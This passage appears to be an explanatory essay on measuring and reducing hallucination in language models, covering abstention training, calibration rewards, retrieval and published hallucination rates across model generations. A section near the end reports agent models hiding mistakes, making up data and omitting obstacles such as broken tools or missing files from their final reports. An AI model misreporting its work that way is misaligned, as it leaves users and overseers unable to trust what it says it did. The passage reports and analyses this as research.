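A risk–coverage curve helps show whether a model has become better at judging which of its answers are right or just answers less often. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are false. To draw the curve, researchers rank the answers by confidence and record the risk as they release more of them, starting with the most confident.

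If a system abstains at random, its risk-coverage curve is flat, because the answers it gives are as likely to be false as those it withholds. If its confidence helps predict which answers are correct, risk (the error rate among the answers it gives) falls as coverage (the share of questions it answers) falls. A system that only becomes more cautious moves along the same curve. If its judgement of its own answers improves, the whole curve drops, and it makes fewer errors at the same coverage. Learning more facts also lowers the curve, so the cleanest comparisons of judgement use the same answers throughout.

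Terven and colleagues had Qwen3 14B write one answer to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then compared two methods of deciding which answers to show. One method asked the original model whether each answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability using 500 marked examples. The other was the trained selector. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the gain came entirely from better selection.

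Retraining the answering model itself gave less clear results. Terven and colleagues ran four versions of the training three times each, and none of the differences they had planned to test was statistically significant. In one version, the reward ignored the threshold in the prompt, but raising the threshold still lowered coverage by about two points, much as it did when the reward matched the prompt. So a model can respond to a number in the prompt even when training gave it no particular incentive to do so.

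The selector also had trouble with NQ-Open, a different collection of questions. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original model did, but at a threshold of 0.85, where at most 15% of the answers should be wrong, 34% were. Its average score over both thresholds was below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better. Strict marking may explain part of this, because a partial human review found that the automatic grader had rejected many correct answers. The score was still slightly negative after the corrections.

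The effect of training with explicit confidence targets looks more like a change in caution. In the paper on this method, the 30-billion-parameter model had a risk–coverage curve very similar overall to that of a model trained on the reward of Damani and colleagues. The new model could move further along the curve when a user asked for high reliability, abstaining more and making fewer errors, but at a given coverage the two were about equally reliable.

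On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. Averaged over ten accuracy targets from 0% to 90%, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by 36.8 points. A model that was right 8.3% of the time at every target would fall short by 37.5 points. So although it answered fewer of these questions than a model with ordinary training, it seems to have been barely able to tell which of its answers were right. The paper suggests that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, leaving few correct answers to pick out. Even so, a model with good judgement would have abstained on nearly all of them at the higher targets.

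Training a model to abstain can make the answers it still gives less accurate. Jha and colleagues trained Granite to say "I don't know" on mathematics problems it had got wrong, then applied reinforcement learning. It abstained on 44% of the problems, but only 39% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 50% before this training. False answers fell from 50% of all problems to 34%, so counting them alone would make the training look like an improvement.

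Calibration doesn't guarantee a good curve either. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 300 answers and 30 are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user who can tolerate only 5% errors can't pick out the safer answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) found in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that models trained on the reward of Damani and colleagues had this problem, partly because they stated confidence only in round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. On mathematics, a user who accepted at most 5% errors could use just 0.8% of the answers.

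Rodriguez and Rohrbach added a reward that depends on other questions in the same batch. For a given error tolerance, such as 5%, the method finds the confidence threshold that allows the most answers. It then rewards correct answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalises the reverse. It also rewards the model for using a wider range of confidence values. The share of usable mathematics answers rose to 42.4% while accuracy stayed at 73.1%, so the model got better at ranking its answers by confidence. But on a smaller Gemma model, the usable share at 5% errors was only 0.7%.

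Training the Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, raised the usable share on other subjects from 12.3% to 23.6%. The model could answer 58% of the questions correctly, but a user with that tolerance would still get no answer to more than three quarters of them, because most of the model's correct answers still couldn't be separated from its guesses.

### Tagging claims by source

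All of these experiments train or prompt a model to judge its own answers to questions that researchers can mark. Scientist AI is meant to use records of who said what to infer the probability of claims nobody has marked, which is harder. Abstention training sets a threshold for answering without inferring such probabilities from those records. It can teach a model not to repeat the claim that people use a tenth of their brains if that question is in the training set, but the model has to generalise to other misconceptions. The calibration error of 0.21 on new subjects suggests that models generalise incompletely.

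There appear to be no published experiments on tagging statements by source, or on training latent variables that represent whether the statements are true. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes the central result of the 2026 paper as a mathematical argument. The success of calibration rewards makes Bengio's general idea more plausible, but it doesn't show that his training procedure would work.

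An early trial would have to test the tagging as well as the training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, so whoever tags the data must decide which causal claims count as established. A trial could deliberately tag some false claims as facts and measure how far the errors spread. It should also cover a subject with few direct measurements, because there the model would have to rely mostly on latent variables, and Bengio's method would differ most from rewarding a model for matching an answer key.

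### Looking up the answer

Developers can also use retrieval, in which a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Neither diagnosis requires retrieval, since an ordinary model with an ordinary training target can copy a birthday from a web page.

Wei and colleagues tested their models with and without retrieved documents. For Qwen2.5 7B before any further training, documents raised correct answers from 22.7% to 38.6% of questions and cut false ones from 61.4% to 46.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but false answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model abstained less. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama's false answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Documents can apparently make a model more likely to answer even when they don't contain all the information it needs.

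With both retrieval and the abstention reward, Llama answered 44.4% of the questions correctly and 18.8% falsely. The reward alone reduced false answers to 20.5%, but Llama then answered only 31.0% correctly. In this experiment, the documents mainly supplied missing facts, and the reward mainly stopped the model from guessing when it lacked them.

We can learn more about the two diagnoses from the errors that remain with retrieval than from its success. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on training models that use retrieval, found a calibration error of 0.318 before it applied its training method, and the model stated many false answers with more than 80% confidence. The model also abstained on some questions that it usually got right when it did answer. Retrieving more documents wouldn't necessarily fix either fault, because both concern how well the model judges the information it has.

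Retrieved documents can also be false, like the Brownsville company's website. Bengio wants to build the distinction between a claim and a fact into training, but a system that searches the web must make that distinction when it answers.

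## Measured hallucination rates since 2023

Successive commercial models differ in size, data, rewards and tools all at once, and their developers disclose little about any of these. Published hallucination rates are therefore weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments are, but they cover the systems people use.

### What the rates count

Suppose a model answers C of 100 questions correctly and E incorrectly, and abstains on the other A. Researchers report its hallucination rate in at least three ways. They divide E by all 100 questions, by the questions the model attempted (C + E), or by the questions it didn't answer correctly (E + A). The table applies all three to two invented models, an older one and its successor.

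| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 60 |
| False answers | 30 | 28 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 12 |
| Errors over all questions | 30% | 28% |
| Errors over attempted questions | 43% | 32% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 50% | 70% |

The newer model answers more questions correctly and makes fewer errors, but the last rate gets worse because the model guesses on a larger share of the questions it can't answer. That rate measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on those questions, so it doesn't show how much of the model's output is false. A model that never abstains scores 100%, even if it gets 99 questions out of 100 right.

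Tests of summarization usually report the share of summaries with at least one claim that the source doesn't support. This share rises with summary length. If 1% of a model's claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, about 10% of its ten-claim summaries will contain an unsupported claim, compared with about 33% of its forty-claim summaries.

### Baselines from 2023 and 2024

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal tests of factual accuracy that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method, so outsiders can't tell which produced the improvement.

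GPT-4 still did badly on obscure facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time when asked about federal court cases. Yet when the software company Vectara launched a leaderboard for summaries of short documents in November 2023, only 3% of GPT-4's summaries contained unsupported material.

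The two tests count different things, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. A summary is usually longer than the answer to a question about a court case, so under the compounding-error argument, summaries should fail more often. The summariser had the facts in its prompt, whereas a model answering from memory may never have learned them. This fits LeCun's point about rare questions better than his formula.

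Vectara later switched to longer and harder documents. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Vectara's July 2026 rates as 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Because the test changed, the rise from the earlier 3% to 7% does not show that OpenAI's models became worse at summarising.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Question writers looked for ones that OpenAI's own models sometimes got wrong, so error rates on SimpleQA are much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and abstained on 35.0%.

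GPT-4o scores higher than Claude if only correct answers count, but if each error subtracts a point, GPT-4o scores about −23 per 100 questions and Claude about −7. Leading models therefore already differed greatly by late 2024 in how readily they guessed, even though both of these wrote one token at a time.

### The rise from o1 to o3

Hallucination rates then rose in OpenAI's reasoning models. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (16 April 2025) compares o3 and the smaller o4-mini with their predecessor o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions. The abstention row is the remainder after subtracting correct and false answers.

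| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA: false | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| PersonQA: abstained | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA: false | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| SimpleQA: abstained | 9 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models have less world knowledge. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more false ones, but said the cause needed more research.

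The subtraction makes this more precise. On PersonQA, o3 answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, which gave it 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. Binary grading counts this as a gain of 12 points. If an error cost a point, o3 would have scored 26 to o1's 31. (The system card doesn't specify whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or of attempted ones. If it is a share of attempted ones, the share of questions that the model attempted still rose, from 56% to 88%.)

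Much of the rise from o1 to o3 comes from o3 guessing more often, and the extra questions it attempted were probably harder for it. Of the questions each model attempted, o1 got 25% wrong and o3 got 36% wrong. A model that starts answering questions it used to decline will usually have a higher error rate on those questions, even if it does no worse on the others.

Kalai and colleagues' account of grading fits this better than the compounding-error argument does. A model that learns to guess should give more correct answers as well as more false ones, and correct answers on PersonQA rose by a quarter. The compounding-error argument could also explain more false answers, because reasoning models write many more tokens, but accumulated mistakes should have made correct answers rarer. Lou and Shin cite further evidence from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found in 2025 that training models to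 reason made them worse at abstaining by an average of 24%, even in subjects that the training covered.

OpenAI hasn't published the rewards it used for o1 and o3, so nobody outside the company can confirm this. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. His caution is reasonable, because errors rose by seven points on SimpleQA, a public test, compared with 17 on PersonQA.

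### The falls from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5 reversed the trend in August 2025. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared the model with o3 on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with web browsing on. When GPT-5 reasoned first, 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. The share of its claims that were false was 65% lower than o3's.

Both models could search the web, so access to documents can't explain the difference, although GPT-5 may have used the documents better. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on memory. The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published for the smaller models suggest how the training on memory changed the model's answers. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini. Just over half of the answers it did give were wrong, against more than three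 quarters of o4-mini's, so it was probably also better than chance at choosing which questions to answer.

Kalai and colleagues' diagnosis predicts a fall like this one if the new training rewarded guessing less. The fall also fits Bengio's broader view that training should reward accuracy about what is true. It doesn't contradict LeCun, who grants that feedback can reduce errors, but his diagnosis gives no reason to expect such a large fall between two models only four months apart.

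Error rates reportedly kept falling in later OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained errors about 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking's, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). This reduction can't simply be combined with GPT-5's to calculate a total, because OpenAI may have used different prompts.

In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measured how often new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

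OpenAI warns that these conversations are much harder than average, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use. The selection may also favour the newer model. If two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, the first will look worse on questions that its own users flagged. The size of any such bias here depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the improvement is real, a general increase in ability looks less likely to be the cause, because *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gave both models 61 on its overall index. Longer reasoning also looks less likely, because OpenAI found the largest improvements at settings where the model reasons very little. The remaining possible causes are better knowledge of the subjects people ask about, different rewards and more abstention, and OpenAI's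 description doesn't distinguish between them.

### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the rate measures guessing. Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, had the highest accuracy at 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. It answered about 41% of all the questions incorrectly and abstained on only 6%.

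GPT-5.4 was similar, with an accuracy of roughly 50% and a hallucination rate close to 89%, according to Aigazine. That works out at about 44 false answers and six abstentions per 100 questions. About 47% of the answers it gave were false. The hallucination rate is higher because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. Voss cites the Stanford AI Index for a rate of about 22% from Grok 4.2, the best of 25 models. Voss describes this as a share of all questions, but it also leaves out those answered correctly.

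Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy or had appeared in public, adds new ones, and corrects others that were ambiguous or wrong. Removing questions that a model always gets right would lower its accuracy without affecting its hallucination rate, because those questions never counted towards the rate. The new and corrected questions can raise or lower the hallucination rate, so results from the two versions don't form a trend.

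On version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's. Fable's higher accuracy shows that it can recall more of the answers, but not how often it guesses when it can't.

Voss reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. It failed to answer at most 55% of the questions correctly, so its false answers came to no more than about 2.3% of all questions. If Astra answered half of the questions correctly, it would have given false answers to nearly 30% of all questions.

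This is the most informative comparison in the public record because both models took the same version of the test. Astra is more accurate, so Carbon's advantage can't come from knowing more of the answers. Carbon must have declined almost every question it would otherwise have got wrong, while still answering nearly half of the test correctly. It may have given up some correct answers by declining, but it could not have done both without some ability to tell its knowledge from its guesses.

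Kalai and colleagues predicted that models could do this if developers rewarded it, and Bengio would expect a low rate from any system that recognises its own uncertainty. The result counts against the strong version of LeCun's diagnosis if Carbon still writes one token at a time. Google hasn't explained which rewards, data or checks on the output account for the figure. If a second model checked each draft, for example, the system would be closer to the kind of search LeCun favours.

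The incentives have also changed, at least on this leaderboard. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its overall index and avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose a model knows 45 answers out of 100. If it declines the other 55, it earns 4.5 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination, or 9.5. If it guesses and gets five right, it earns 5 points for accuracy and none for avoiding hallucination. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty for guessing in a ranking that developers already care about. But OpenAI's models still guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly, so the incentive hasn't had the same effect on every developer.

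### Easy questions and repeated attempts

Most of these tests use obscure facts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google, instead uses 544 questions that are easy for people but were built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

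The fall means that many errors are intermittent, and that a model often fails on a question it can answer. If the models had failed on the same few questions every time, requiring consistency would have made no difference. For example, a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would get five attempts in a row right about 86% of the time. Missing knowledge can't explain intermittent errors, which resemble the faulty retrieval in the taxi network. That network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position.

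Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text. This gives some support to LeCun's long-standing argument that models trained mainly on text learn too little from sight, though how much depends on how many of the questions involved images. Imitation of human assertions explains these mistakes less naturally, because people rarely misdescribe a simple picture the way models do.

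### Obstacles missing from reports

A model working as an agent can also mislead its user about what it has done. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

GPT-6 Astra had seemed a clear improvement in this respect. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is broken. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

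The next models partly reversed this. OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests the newer models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the similar scores are not reassuring, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

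Every sentence in a report that leaves out an obstacle may be true, so the omission isn't always a hallucination. But a user who reads that an analysis is finished will assume the model found all the files. The model had run into the obstacle itself, so a gap in its training data or the lack of a world model probably isn't the cause. Bengio's complaint that post-training teaches models to please people applies more directly. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests the models could have mentioned the obstacles all along.

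Another possible cause is brevity. OpenAI advertises that both models do demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of software questions because it was more likely to omit key facts. A reward for short answers could produce both effects, but this is only a guess, as OpenAI hasn't said what changed in training.

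### Invented citations in court

Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting briefs that cited 15 nonexistent cases and included eight invented quotations.

An eightfold rise in cases could reflect wider use of AI and better detection, as well as any change in how often models invent citations. If lawyers and litigants used AI for ten times as many filings, and the share of those filings with an invented case fell by half, the number of bad filings would still rise fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fabricated citations, so they probably catch more of them, though the tracker still misses any that nobody noticed.

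The number of cases is also small compared with the courts' caseload. Lou and Shin report that about 20 million civil cases are filed in US state courts each year, and in roughly three quarters of them at least one party has no lawyer. People without lawyers are the least able to check a citation. They may also leave out important facts when they describe a dispute, and Lou and Shin cite a finding that models silently fill such gaps with assumptions about 41% of the time. But experienced lawyers also submit invented citations, and prominent firms were still doing so in April 2026.

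The court record therefore shows that the problem persists, but we can't use it to measure the rate or to decide between the diagnoses. We can seldom tell from a filing which model produced it, whether the model could search a legal database, or how the lawyer worded the request. The same limits apply to the review that Deloitte Australia wrote for the government for about AU$440,000. The firm refunded part of the fee in October 2025 because the review contained invented academic references and an invented quotation.

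Citations can be wrong even when an answer is right. Voss describes October 2026 research by the marketing firm First Page Sage, which found that on the three lowest-ranked AI platforms it studied, the cited source was more likely to be wrong than the answer. It also found that platforms that declined more questions hallucinated less overall. This would be expected from the abstention results, though the platforms also differ in many other ways.

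### Audits of news answers

Audits come closer to measuring a rate, because the auditors choose the questions and check every answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluate about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, appeared in 31%, and major problems of accuracy, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%.

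The 45% includes faults such as missing context, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The assistants could look up news on the web, so many of the errors arose even though the facts were available. Attributing a claim to the wrong outlet is a failure to track who said what, which Bengio's communication acts are meant to record.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The share in which the chatbot declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share that answered without repeating the claim rose from 51% to 65%. The change from o1 to o3 was similar, with fewer abstentions and more answers of both kinds, correct and false.

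The claims that NewsGuard uses change from month to month, so part of the rise could come from harder questions. The chatbots had also gained wider access to live web search, which o3's results don't depend on. NewsGuard blames the increase on this access, because chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events can now find an answer, sometimes on a site that publishes propaganda. Bengio's diagnosis fits such errors well, since the chatbot treats a published claim as fact. But the chatbots also stopped declining questions that same year, and NewsGuard's totals don't separate the additional falsehoods caused by this change from those caused by web search.
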